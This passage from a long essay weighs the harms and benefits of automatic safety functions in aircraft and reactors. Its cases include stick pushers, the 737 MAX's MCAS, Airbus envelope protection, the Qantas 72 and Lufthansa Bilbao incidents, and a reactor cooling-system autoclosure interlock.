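This accident also gives some support to the case for removal. The wing was not close to stalling when the shaker started, and the aircraft stalled because of what the captain did next. The crash is therefore partly an example of harm from crews' responses to warnings, the term f·p in the earlier inequality. The Q400's pusher also acts only after the wing has stalled, and here the captain overpowered it. But the accident is evidence against the premise that a trained pilot will lower the nose without help. The captain had a warning and three nose-down pushes, and he pulled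 back. The NTSB asked for an additional low-speed alert and for better stall training, including practice with the pusher.

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, crashed less than four months later, on 1 June 2009. The captain had left the cockpit to two co-pilots when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the conclusion of the BEA, the French accident investigator (no relation to the airline), that the inconsistent speeds disconnected the autopilot and put the flight controls into "alternate law". In this degraded mode, the aircraft no longer had automatic protection against high angles of attack.

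The pilot's nose-up commands then slowed the aircraft until it stalled. The stall warning sounded more than 70 times as the A330 fell at up to 11,000 feet per minute, according to AINonline's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012). The angle of attack was between 35 and 45 degrees. The crew did not attempt a recovery.

The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit body that studies accidents, writes that the crew either thought the stall warnings were false or took the airframe's shaking as a sign of flying too fast. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists among the causes that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. If they did dismiss the warnings as false, it was probably because their speed displays had just failed, which gave them grounds to doubt other instruments. Childs described a different kind of distrust,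 which pilots had picked up over years from other people's incidents.

Air France 447 is the most informative of these accidents for the dispute about removal, because an aircraft designed with envelope protection was flying without it, and a clear warning to the crew did not prevent the crash. However, the protection was missing because it depended on sensors that ice could block, so the accident supports the case for sturdier sensors as much as the case for envelope protection.

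Investigators also write long reports only about the crews who failed. The 163 genuine stick shaker activations in the Australian figures were mostly momentary, and none ended in a stall. If the activations were independent and the reporting complete, the true stall rate would be below about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. So pilots who get a stick shaker nearly always respond correctly. The case for a pusher rests on the few events in which the crew are ill, exhausted, startled or badly mistaken about what the aircraft is doing, and greater ordinary flying skill might not help.

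### Asking for an earlier push

In 1988 the NTSB doubted whether the Metro III needed a pusher. In 2012 it wanted the pusher on another turboprop to do more. An Empire Airlines ATR 42, a cargo flight, had crashed short of the runway at Lubbock, Texas, in January 2009 after its crew let the speed decay in icing conditions. Both pilots survived. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2012) traces the problem to a mismatch between the angles at which the wing stalled and the protection acted:

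| | Clean wing | Wing with ice |
|---|---|---|
| Wing stalls at | 14.4° | 8.4° in wind tunnel tests; about 8° at Lubbock |
| Stick shaker starts at | 11.6° | 7° |
| Stick pusher fires at | no lower than 11.5° | no lower than 11.5° |

Turning on the ATR 42's ice protection lowered the stick shaker's threshold but not the stick pusher's, so with ice on the wing the aircraft would stall well before the pusher activated. At Lubbock, the shaker gave one second's warning, the aircraft rolled to 34 degrees, and the pusher never activated. The NTSB asked the FAA to require a lower pusher angle on the ATR 42 in icing, and to check every US-certified transport aircraft with a pusher for the same weakness. Other aircraft, including the larger ATR 72, already lowered both thresholds.

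The board acknowledged that an earlier push would not have prevented this crash, because the aircraft was too low, but argued that it would have helped had the aircraft been a few hundred feet higher. The obvious drawback of the lower angle is more false pushes, because a pusher set to fire at 8 degrees has less room for gusts and sensor errors than one set at 11.5. The board did not estimate how many more there would be. The FAA had already turned down a related request to reassess stall warnings in ice across the existing fleet, saying in 2009 that the cost of the study would exceed any safety benefit.

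The two recommendations are consistent, and neither follows from a general view about automation. The NTSB questioned one pusher because its original purpose might have disappeared, and it wanted to extend another because that pusher was not achieving its purpose.

### The repaired MCAS

In November 2020, the FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again with MCAS still installed, and the European and Canadian regulators did the same in January 2021.

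Boeing's new MCAS software compares the readings of both angle-of-attack vanes, and if they disagree by more than a set amount, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. If both vanes show a high angle, MCAS moves the tailplane once and cannot act again until the angle has come down and a new event begins. The software limits the size of that movement so that a pilot can still control the aircraft by pulling back on the column. A single bad vane can therefore no longer trigger MCAS, which reduces s, and the tailplane movements no longer repeat and add up, which reduces r.

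Regulators kept MCAS to meet the handling requirement for which Boeing had added it. Removing it would have meant exempting the MAX from that requirement or changing the rule, as Marko's proposal implied.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also flew the aircraft without MCAS. Its executive director, Patrick Ky, said the tests had confirmed that the MAX was stable and had no tendency to pitch up even with the function off. This largely supported Marko's view that the aircraft was manageable without MCAS. It also helped make the repair acceptable, because a system that switches itself off when two vanes disagree leaves the crew to finish the flight without it, and a regulator can only approve that if the aircraft is safe without it. The same design would be harder to defend on an aircraft prone to a deep stall.

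Marko's own department eventually accepted the repair. According to the timeline in Transport Canada's *Leading to the return to service of the Boeing 737 MAX aircraft*, its staff worked on the redesign until August 2020, using a large quantity of engineering data and the results of the FAA's certification flights. The department validated the design changes in December and made them mandatory in January 2021, fourteen months after the email. This doesn't prove Marko was wrong when he wrote it, because the design he objected to was still changing and much of the testing came later.

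### A false push on the Pilatus PC-12

Regulators still respond to false pushes mainly with repairs. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2025) describes a test flight of the Pilatus PC-12/47E, a Swiss single-engined turboprop, on which the crew flew manoeuvres close to zero g. When they later landed with the flaps at 40 degrees, the aural stall warning, stick shaker and stick pusher all activated at a higher airspeed than they should have. EASA judged that this could increase the pilots' workload and possibly reduce their control of the aircraft.

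The remedy is new software, which owners must install within twelve months, and a revision of the pilot's handbook. EASA consulted on its draft for four weeks and received no comments, and therefore no proposals to remove the pusher. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pilatus Aircraft Ltd. Airplanes* (2026) adopts the same measures for US aircraft from 14 July 2026. In its March 2026 proposal, the FAA estimated that the directive would affect 265 aircraft at a cost of $340 each: $255 for three hours' work on the software and $85 for revising the handbook.

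A repair at that price needs little justification. The Cirrus Vision Jet, a small single-engined jet, had three reports of its stall protection or a related system engaging wrongly. AVweb reports that the manufacturers traced the probable cause to an assembly fault in the angle-of-attack sensors, and that the FAA ordered owners to replace the sensors before the next flight. In both cases, engineers had a specific cause to fix, and the repair did not add another layer of protection.

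### Does each repair add complexity?

According to Linh Le of the FAA, Marko saw the MCAS revisions as a series of band-aids. That worry is reasonable, because a repair can introduce new parts, new failure modes and new warnings for the crew to interpret.

The Trident's pusher is a small example of how a protective function can add equipment and, with it, new ways to make a mistake. Investigators found that a valve in the pusher's compressed-air supply was one-sixth of a turn out of position, because someone at the airline had removed a locking wire and not replaced it. The loss of pressure made no real difference to the pushes, but it may have lit a warning lamp next to the one for the droops. The inquiry considered whether a pilot had confused the two lamps and moved the droop lever, but found this hard to believe.

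Repair can reverse the decision to remove the invented pusher that misfires once in five years. Its false pushes cause the loss of 0.002 aircraft a year and it saves 0.00095, so without repair it should be removed. Suppose engineers limit its force, and r falls from 0.01 to 0.002. The harm drops to 0.0004. The weaker push is also less effective in a real stall, so qa doubles to 0.01 and the benefit falls slightly, to 0.0009. The repaired pusher is clearly worth keeping. But if the repair also adds a monitor whose fault warnings are as frequent and as risky as in the earlier example, those warnings add 0.0005 to the harm. The total is then 0.0009, which equals the benefit, so keeping the repaired pusher is no better than removing it.

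The objection applies to some repairs but not others. Replacing a wrongly assembled vane with a correctly assembled one adds nothing to the aircraft. New software may contain new errors, but it need not give the crew more to do. Cross-checks and monitors add warnings and occasions when the function is unavailable, and their designers should have to count both.

A limit on the function's authority also protects against faults that nobody has yet found, which were Marko's main fear. Calibrating a vane prevents only calibration faults, whereas a limit that lets the pilot overcome the function works against any false action, whatever its cause. The limit must actually leave the pilot in control, however, and Marko complained in 2019 that Boeing's did not.

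After 118 deaths, and with two earlier incidents in the airline's files, the Staines inquiry recommended a device to lock the droop lever at low speed. It accepted that a designer must weigh the danger against "the risk of over-complication", and it wrote that before 1970 such a device would have looked like over-elaboration. No other airliner had one. The inquiry also recommended training, but did not think training was a reason to leave the lever unguarded.

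## The case for keeping the function but letting the operator overrule it

Boeing kept MCAS when it repaired the software, but limited it so that the pilot can overcome it. Pilots can overpower some other automatic functions by pulling harder on the column, and can switch others off. A designer can also replace the automatic action with a warning and leave the response to a person, as US reactor operators did when they replaced an interlock with an alarm.

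The pilot's task depends on which of these designs is used. Pulling against a false push takes strength, but the pilot doesn't have to diagnose the fault. To use an off switch, the pilot has to decide that the function is wrong and then find the right control. If the function only warns, the pilot has to take all the corrective action in a real emergency.

In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, written for the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American pilots' union, Rogers (1999) argued that aircraft should have full protection and a simple way for the pilot to disengage it in an emergency. He wanted this override because designers can't foresee every situation, so a system that rules out pilot error may replace it with design error. Marko had a similar worry about MCAS, but Rogers wanted to keep the protection. He praised the Embraer EMB-145, a regional jet on which one button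 on the control yoke disables the stick pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim. On some older aircraft without such a control, crews had to hold the column back against a faulty pusher.

One of his examples is a landing accident rather than a stall. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw and slid on a film of water. Its software blocked the reverse thrust and the ground spoilers, panels that help slow an aircraft after landing, until it detected weight on both main wheels. By then, there was too little runway left to stop. The accident report recommended a study of whether pilots could have emergency use of these devices regardless of the software. Airbus adjusted the logic but did not add an override. An override would have had its own danger, since the lock stops pilots from using the devices in the air by mistake.

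### Hard and soft limits

On Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, the limit on angle of attack is *hard*, meaning the pilot can't exceed it while the flight computers are working normally. According to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2002) for two versions of the Airbus A340, the protection replaces a stall warning in normal operation, and the crew can't override it. The FAA wrote these conditions because its existing rules had no adequate criteria for such a system.

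The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, describes how the protection works on the Airbus A321. The computers use two angles of attack, AlphaProt and the slightly larger AlphaMax. Once the measured angle reaches AlphaProt in manual flight, the position of the pilot's sidestick sets the angle. If the pilot lets go, the computers move the elevators until the measured angle returns to AlphaProt. If the pilot pulls all the way back, the angle rises no further than AlphaMax.

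This behaviour belongs to "normal law", the standard rules by which the computers turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. After certain failures the aircraft drops into alternate law, as Air France 447 did, or into "direct law", which has no protections. Airbus (2023) points out that the protections remain available after any single system failure. It also reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 per cent on the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. Newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, so the protections may not account for all of that reduction. Airbus also lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among the aircraft with this kind of protection, so the figure is little help in choosing between its design and Boeing's.

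Boeing's limits on the 777 are *soft*. As the pilot approaches one, the controls become heavier and warnings come on, but a pilot who keeps pulling can go past it. In an example from Aviation Today (1999), a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull more than the 2.5 g the structure is designed for, even 5 g. The pilot can also use a guarded switch on the overhead panel to shut off the primary flight computers and connect the pilot's controls directly to the control surfaces.

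One argument for soft limits, which the pilot can overrule, is that sensors can fail together. John Cashman, Boeing's flight test director, told Rogers about lightning strikes that had welded both angle-of-attack vanes in place. Rogers argued that if the pilot can't overrule a false stall signal, the aircraft may not be able to fly slowly enough to land.

Another part concerns strength. US rules require a structure to withstand 50 per cent more than its design load, or about 3.8 g. Rogers calculated that an A320 built to take 2.5 g at its take-off weight of 169,750 pounds could in theory take 4.9 g at 130,000 pounds, near the end of a flight, with the same margin included:

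2.5 × 1.5 × 169,750 ÷ 130,000 = 4.9

Rogers reported that an Airbus engineering executive told him no analysis supported the higher figure. But Rogers still thought a pilot about to hit the ground should be free to risk the structure, because "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact".

In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 overstressed its tail while recovering from a roll and a near-vertical dive. Ellerbroek, Rodriguez Martin and colleagues (2016) write in *Design and evaluation of a Flight Envelope Protection haptic feedback system* that a hard limit would have made the recovery impossible. However, Airbus's hard limits also restrict bank and speed, so an aircraft with them might not have entered the dive.

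The F-16 fighter is a better example for Rogers. Its designers gave it hard limits based on calculations that had not predicted a deep stall. The aircraft could in fact enter one, and the software then did not allow enough control movement to escape, so the pilot's last option was to eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override. The BAC One-Eleven showed why protection must act before a deep stall, but the F-16's limits hindered recovery from one.

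### Comparing the two designs

Rogers's committee flew a Boeing 777-300 in Seattle and an Airbus A330-200 in Toulouse through the manoeuvre crews use when warned that they are about to hit the ground. On the A330, the pilot pulls the stick all the way back and applies full thrust, and the computers hold the best angle of attack or the maximum permitted load. On the 777, the pilot raises the nose to about 20 degrees and then has to keep the aircraft just short of the stall warning.

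Neither the A330 nor the 777 had a distinct advantage when the pilots applied a set control input, but when they had to adjust their inputs to reach a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330. The 777 could pitch up faster and pull more g, which shortened its time below the starting height but did not always reduce the height it lost.

The test pilots still preferred soft limits. They acknowledged that this preference was subjective and based on the possibility of situations designers had not foreseen. Their measurements better support the compromise Rogers recommended, a hard limit with an override button. With this design, a pilot who pulls all the way back gets the A330's consistent performance and can press the button if that isn't enough.

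The hard limit only helps pilots who trust it. Before these tests, no US airline that flew the Airbus taught its pilots to pull the stick all the way back, as recommended, because none thought it prudent.

The simulator evidence is less direct. Ellerbroek and colleagues kept the Airbus protection and added a sidestick that stiffened near a limit and vibrated closer to the stall. Seven A330 pilots flew a simulated A320 at Delft University of Technology. They flew with and without this feedback, both in normal law and in alternate law, which had no stall protection. In one scenario they met wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and had to fly close to the maximum angle of attack to escape. In the other they made an approach in gusts while ice built up on the wing.

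In wind shear, the feedback helped the pilots stay closer to the required angle, especially in alternate law, and the differences were statistically significant. In icing, it had no significant effect on how far they overshot the turn towards the runway, and the margins from the stall showed no clear pattern. One pilot stalled in that turn and crashed. The paper's abstract claims better performance in both scenarios, but the flight measurements support this only for wind shear.

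In the experiment, pilots in wind shear pulled back more when the stick became stiffer. This was the correct response to wind shear, but it suggests that a soft limit that makes the control heavier lets pilots feel where the limit is without necessarily stopping them. The experiment did not test whether pilots should be able to exceed a limit.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight computers with speed, height, angle of attack and other measurements, began sending data with false spikes. Two minutes later, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack data by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

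The ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) describes a flaw in the algorithm that processed the angle of attack. Repeated spikes from a single faulty unit could produce a nose-down command, even though the aircraft had two healthy units. The spikes had to come 1.2 seconds apart, according to the ATSB findings quoted in a blog post, flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. Airbus's statement that protection survives any single failure is about whether the function remains available, but here a single failure made it act when it shouldn't have.

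The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal reports, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, and the aircraft responded once the command ended. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

No pilot could have diagnosed the first pitch-down command and switched off the protection in two seconds. Soft limits would have let the captain oppose it sooner, but probably not soon enough to protect the passengers. An off switch might have prevented the second pitch-down, if the crew had worked out that the protection had caused the first.

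This was the only known case of the flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. If each aircraft flew 4,000 hours a year, that would be one false action in about 7,000 aircraft-years, compared with one in 20 for the hypothetical pusher that engineers should keep. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that bad data from any one unit could no longer affect it. Repair was a better remedy than an override, which would have come too late to prevent most of the harm.

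### The Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao

An override was much more useful to the crew of a Lufthansa A321 that took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. About eight minutes into the climb, when it was −35°C outside, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in position and from then on showed about 4.5 degrees, whatever the aircraft did.

The flight computers compare all three vanes and reject one that strays too far from the average. Otherwise they use the first two and keep the third for comparison. This works if one vane fails, but here the first two had failed at nearly the same angle, so they agreed with each other. The vane the computers rejected was the third, the only one that was working.

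A constant reading of 4.5 degrees was harmless at first. But AlphaProt decreases as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and it fell to 4.2 degrees as the A321 climbed and accelerated. The protection did not act immediately, because with the autopilot on it activates only when the reading is a full degree above AlphaProt. The captain noticed that the AlphaProt marking on the speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the climb, disengaged the autopilot and lowered the nose slightly.

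That reasonable response set off the protection. With the autopilot off, the computers treated the aircraft as too close to a stall and lowered the nose to bring the measured angle down. The frozen vanes could not register the change, so the computers kept commanding the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back, but within 15 seconds the aircraft had stopped climbing and pitched nose-down, and it was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, the co-pilot told the captain that the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing some 4,000 feet.

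The stick had some effect because pulling it back commands an angle of attack above AlphaProt. The computers stopped lowering the nose once the commanded angle matched the frozen reading, so the captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back to fly level. At a higher speed, even AlphaMax could have fallen below the frozen reading, and then pulling the stick all the way back would not have stopped the descent. Airbus later warned crews that this could happen.

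The crew now had a stable aircraft but no suitable procedure in their handbook. They reset two of the flight computers, without success, and sent text messages to Lufthansa's technicians. An onboard maintenance message referred to the third vane, which was working correctly. The technicians suggested checking the vane readings and, if necessary, switching off the air data reference unit connected to that vane. The crew switched it off, saw no change and switched it back on.

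After looking at the readings, the technicians realised that the first two vanes might have frozen. At 8:59, about 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off the second unit. The computers, which had already rejected the third, dropped into alternate law, and the stall protection stopped. The pilots no longer had to hold the stick back, and the autopilot worked again. They spent the rest of the flight getting used to the new mode and preparing for landing, and landed safely.

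On 8 December Airbus sent operators an emergency procedure, which EASA made mandatory the next day. If the AlphaProt marking behaved abnormally, crews were to switch off two of the three air data units, which would put the aircraft into alternate law. This works whichever vanes have frozen, so pilots don't have to identify the bad ones, a task that had taken the technicians most of an hour. Airbus called the procedure temporary and was working on a permanent solution at the same time.

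The BFU examined all three vanes at their manufacturer and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. An airline therefore could not have prevented a recurrence just by replacing a bad part. When engineers don't yet know the cause of a fault, being able to switch off the function can protect crews.

### Silencing the 737 MAX stick shaker

A false angle-of-attack reading can also set off a warning that doesn't stop. On Lion Air flight 610, the faulty vane that triggered MCAS also kept the captain's stick shaker vibrating for most of the flight. The constant noise makes it harder for a crew to think and talk while they look for the fault.

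When Canada and the European Union cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in January 2021, they allowed crews to stop a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, a step the FAA had not adopted. In December 2022 the US Congress went further and required Boeing's aircraft to have a built-in way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

That law tied its deadlines to the FAA's certification of the MAX 10, the longest version of the 737 MAX. New MAX aircraft must have the change starting one year after that certification, and airlines must have it on their existing aircraft within three years of it. The FAA had not certified the MAX 10 by the beginning of 2026, so neither deadline can fall before 2027. Until those deadlines, airlines can fly aircraft without the new control, and Canadian and European crews can still use the circuit breaker.

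Silencing a warning is a mild override, because the pilot was already flying the aircraft and loses only information. That loss still matters if the aircraft later comes close to a real stall.

### Overruling a correct action

The main objection to overrides is that pilots will use them when the function is right. At Staines someone switched off a stick pusher that was preventing a real stall, and at Buffalo the captain overpowered one. A hard limit exists to prevent this, and a soft limit would not reliably do so because a startled pilot may keep pulling back.

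The invented pusher that misfires once in five years shows how much misuse would cancel the benefit. Without an override, its false pushes destroy 0.002 aircraft a year. Suppose a cut-out button reduces the chance of a crash after a false push from one in a hundred to one in five hundred. False pushes then destroy 0.0004, and genuine stalls that defeat both pusher and pilot add 0.00005. Let m be the share of genuine pushes that the pilot wrongly cancels, and suppose that each of these ends in a crash. With one demand every hundred years, misuse adds 0.01 × m. An aircraft with no pusher loses 0.001 a year, so keeping the pusher and its button is better than removal only if

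0.0004 + 0.00005 + 0.01 × m < 0.001

The limit is m = 0.055, or about one genuine push in eighteen. Nobody has a good estimate of m for a real aircraft, and it probably varies a lot with how the override works. An off switch requires a deliberate act, so a pilot is less likely to use it by reflex than to pull on the column. But a pilot can still act deliberately on a mistaken belief, as happened at Staines.

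An override is safe only if the pilot can recognise when the protection is acting wrongly. A false push and a correct one feel the same on the column, so the pilot needs other evidence. The Lufthansa crew compared the aircraft's pitch and engine power with the values in their handbook and confirmed that their airspeed was correct, which was good evidence that the aircraft was not close to a stall. Ellerbroek and colleagues note that when an aircraft responds strangely, its pilots may not know whether it is damaged, the protection is acting or the other pilot is moving a separate stick. A display that shows when the protection is acting, and which sensor reading triggered it, would help.

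The control also has to be within reach. The EMB-145's button is on the yoke, under the pilot's hand, while the 777's guarded switch is overhead, where a pilot is less likely to press it by accident but needs longer to find it. The yoke makes more sense for a stick pusher that might activate just above a runway, but an overhead switch is enough for a fault that crews can control while they read a procedure.

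Finally, the pilot needs time. The Lufthansa crew started at about 31,000 feet and lost about 4,000 before they regained level flight. This fault appears at speeds that aircraft mostly reach at high altitude, so other crews would probably have had room to recover too. They would also need time to adjust after using the override, because switching off the air data units leaves the aircraft in alternate law, the mode in which the crew of Air France 447 stalled. The Air France crew entered that mode without warning, at night, with unreliable speed displays, whereas the Lufthansa pilots chose it in daylight, knew what they had given up, and had almost an hour to practise before they landed.

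## Whether the function causes more harm than it prevents

For stick pushers and MCAS, people mostly have to guess how much harm the function causes and prevents. US nuclear engineers had better figures for the autoclosure interlock, a circuit that automatically closed valves in the cooling system of pressurised-water reactors. Analysts counted the times it closed the valves wrongly over about two hundred reactor-years, and estimated the risks of keeping it and of removing it. In 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted that many plants could be safer without it.

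### Two valves and a weak pipe

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If nothing removes this heat, the water around the fuel boils away and the fuel eventually melts.

The Vogtle plant in Georgia is a typical example. *Residual Heat Removal System Autoclosure Interlock Removal Report* (Miller, Hupp and colleagues, 1991), an analysis by the reactor's manufacturer, Westinghouse, describes how the plant cools down. In normal operation, a pressure of about 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi) keeps the reactor's water from boiling. After a shutdown, the steam generators remove the heat at first. Once the water has cooled to about 350°F (177°C) and its pressure is below 365 psi, operators start the residual heat removal system, which pumps water from the reactor's pipes through a heat exchanger and back.

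The pipes of this second system are much weaker, with a design pressure of only 600 psi, and most of them run outside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. Two motor-driven valves in series on the suction pipe separate them from the reactor, and both should be closed whenever the reactor is at full pressure. If both were open or broken, reactor water could burst the pipes and escape outside the containment. Engineers call this accident Event V, its name in a 1975 reactor safety study.

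Each valve had two interlocks that responded to the reactor's pressure. One blocked commands to open the valve when the pressure was above a limit, typically 425 psi. The other, the autoclosure interlock, closed an open valve when the pressure rose above a higher limit, typically 600 psi. Before US authorities began to require autoclosure in 1971, plants had relied mainly on closing both valves and disconnecting their power.

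The autoclosure interlock had a narrow purpose. Relief valves protected the weak pipes from a sudden rise in pressure during cooling, because the valves that the interlock closed took about two minutes to shut. The NRC was most worried that an operator starting up the reactor would close one of these valves and forget the other, according to its evaluation of the proposal to remove the interlock, *Acceptance for Referencing WCAP-11736 Rev. 0.0, Residual Heat Removal System Autoclosure Interlock* (Thadani, 1989). An operator who forgot both would notice, because the reactor could not build up pressure. If only one is forgotten, the start-up looks normal, but a single valve is holding back the full pressure of the reactor.

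According to the NRC's *Issue 99*, the relays in Westinghouse plants closed a valve when they lost current. If an instrument power supply failed, the relays responded as if the pressure were too high, and one of the valves closed. Both valves were on the same pipe, so closing either one stopped the flow. The reactor lost its cooling, and the pump could be damaged because no water was coming in.

A circuit that closes a valve when it loses power would count as failing safely under IEC 61508, the standard described earlier, if closing the valve were always safe. For this pipe, closing the valve is safe only at full pressure. The valves need to be open during a shutdown, which is also when technicians work on power supplies and recalibrate instruments.

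### Counting the false closures

The industry's Nuclear Safety Analysis Center listed 27 occasions up to 1981 when a closing suction valve had interrupted cooling. An actual rise in pressure caused two of them. The other 25 were false closures, which occurred over 206 reactor-years, a rate of 0.12 per reactor per year, or about one every eight years per reactor. Only one valve closed in 22 of these cases, and both closed in the other three.

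An NRC office later found 130 losses of cooling at US pressurised-water reactors between 1976 and 1983. Automatic closure of the valves had caused 37 of them (28 per cent). In *Improved Reliability of Residual Heat Removal Capability in PWRs*, a Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the NRC, Chu, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (1988) found 64 false closures in records from 1976 to 1986. The three lists cover overlapping periods, so their counts should not be added together, but all three show that false closures were common.

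The count of twenty-five false actions and two real pressure rises is poor evidence of how often the interlock was needed, because the list contains only events that interrupted cooling. The interlock's main purpose was to close a valve that operators had forgotten to close during start-up. If it had done so, cooling would not have stopped and the event would not have been listed.

The two real pressure rises were not clear successes either. The relief valves sit beyond the suction valves, so when the suction valves close, the relief valves can no longer relieve reactor pressure. Thadani lists one benefit of removal as that the suction valves would stay open in such an event. The list gives a good estimate of s, the rate of false actions, but almost no information about d, the rate of real demands.

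Plant staff had already begun to work around the interlock. Several plants disconnected the power to the valves during shutdown or before anyone worked on the instruments, so the valves stayed open. At Vogtle, the procedure for lowering the reactor's water level included disconnecting the interlock's wires.

### From a closed valve to a damaged core

A false closure is harmful only if the operators fail to restore cooling and the other ways of cooling the reactor fail too. The NRC estimated how often all of this would happen by multiplying four numbers:

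0.12 × 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000048

The estimate of 4.8 core melts per million reactor-years is the product of four numbers. The first is the rate of false valve closures, 0.12 per reactor-year. The second is the chance that operators fail to restore cooling, 0.04, which is based on one event in 25. In that event, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, operators had to refill the system and remove trapped air, which took two and a half hours. The NRC counted it as a failure, although it caused no lasting damage. In the other 24 events, operators reopened the valves immediately. The last two numbers are the chances that the steam generators have no feedwater (0.1) and that the charging pumps, which add water to the reactor, are also unavailable (0.01).

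The last two numbers came from engineering judgement, and the NRC warned that they might be too optimistic. Plants did not have to keep this equipment ready during a cold shutdown, and staff often maintained it then. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 80-12*, the report on the Davis-Besse event, describes many systems as out of service for maintenance and testing, as was typical during cold shutdown.

Chu and colleagues started from an industry study of the Zion plant in Illinois. It estimated that, during one part of a refuelling shutdown, there was a 6 per cent chance that maintenance had disabled both of the plant's charging pump trains. Replacing the 0.01 in the NRC's calculation with 0.06 raises its estimate from 4.8 to about 29 in a million. The count of false closures was the most reliable part of the calculation, but the resulting estimate could still be several times too low.

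The NRC then calculated the effect of a repair, assuming that engineers would change the logic so that a valve closed only when two channels agreed. This would reduce false closures from 0.12 to 0.018 a year, and better alarms and procedures would halve the operators' failure rate to 0.02. The published calculation is 0.018 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.36 in a million. The 1 appears to be a misprint for 0.1, the feedwater factor used earlier, because the stated result requires 0.1. With that correction, the repair would cut the estimated risk from false closures by more than 90% and leave the interlock in place.

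### Frequent events and dangerous ones

Chu and colleagues compared removal with two other ways of making shutdown safer:

| Change | Reduction in losses of cooling | Reduction in core damage from them |
|---|---|---|
| Better pump instruments, with an alarm and emergency procedures | none | 90% |
| Better measurement of the reactor's water level | 22% | 78% |
| Removing the autoclosure interlock | 60% | 8% |

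Removal would prevent more losses of cooling than either of the other options, but it would do the least to prevent core damage. A false closure can happen at any time during a shutdown, but there is usually plenty of water above the fuel, and operators can quickly reopen the valve. The more dangerous losses of cooling happen after operators drain some of the water so that technicians can work on the steam generators. If they drain slightly too much, the pumps suck in air. Recovery then takes longer, and there is less water to absorb the heat in the meantime.

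This happened at Diablo Canyon in California in April 1987, when the pumps were out of action for 85 minutes and the water boiled. *Loss of Decay Heat Removal Function at Pressurized Water Reactors* (Jordan, 1987), an internal NRC memo, lists 37 losses of cooling caused by low water over about ten years. These are separate from the 37 automatic closures in the other list. Although the counts are equal, low water accounts for far more of the danger in Chu and colleagues' model.

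Chu and colleagues attribute 60 per cent of losses to the interlock, about twice the 28 per cent in the NRC's list. They counted any interruption of the working cooling train, even if a spare was available, which may explain some of the difference. But the two estimates of core damage are close. Chu and colleagues put the total from losses of cooling at about 43 per million reactor-years, and 8 per cent of that is 3.4. The NRC's estimate for false closures was 4.8. Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about people and backup equipment, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

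The 90 per cent reduction for better instruments is probably too high, because Chu and colleagues assumed that operators with the new alarm would always diagnose the problem and begin the right response. The estimate still helps explain what the NRC did next. Its *Regulatory analysis for the resolution of Generic Issue 99* named false closures, from "misapplication of the autoclosure interlocks", and air in the pumps as the two main ways to lose cooling.

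In October 1988 the NRC asked plants to improve their instruments, procedures and administrative controls, and expected these changes to cut the risk of core damage by a factor of ten. It recommended removing the interlock but did not require it, because removal would reduce the risk only slightly further. If removal cut the remaining risk by 8 per cent, it would prevent only about 0.3 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years.

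### The leak on the other side of the comparison

All these figures are for the harm that the interlock caused. The NRC's first estimate did not include the harm that the interlock prevented. In that estimate, the NRC assumed that the repaired logic was as reliable as the original, and it acknowledged that it had not considered whether leaks outside the containment might become more likely.

In 1985, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories compared the risks of core melt from lost cooling and from Event V. Thadani quotes their conclusion that the combined frequency was lowest with no autoclosure interlocks. With the interlocks, loss of cooling was the largest contributor under every assumption they tried about how often it would lead to a core melt. Without the interlocks, it contributed about as much as Event V or less, at least on their best estimates.

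The NRC office that had counted the 130 losses of cooling was more cautious. It thought removal was most likely a good idea, but wanted each plant assessed individually because their designs differed so much. An internal NRC memo from the same year required any plant that asked for removal to show a net improvement in safety.

Westinghouse's customers then paid for an analysis of four representative plants, and the NRC accepted it in August 1989. The agency found that removal could produce a net safety benefit if plants made five improvements:

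- an alarm for each valve that sounds if the valve is open when the pressure is too high
- a position signal for the alarm that keeps working when operators disconnect the valve's power
- revised operating procedures
- where feasible, disconnecting the valves' power before testing them for leaks, so that they stay in the position in which staff tested them
- valve motors too weak to open the valves against full reactor pressure.

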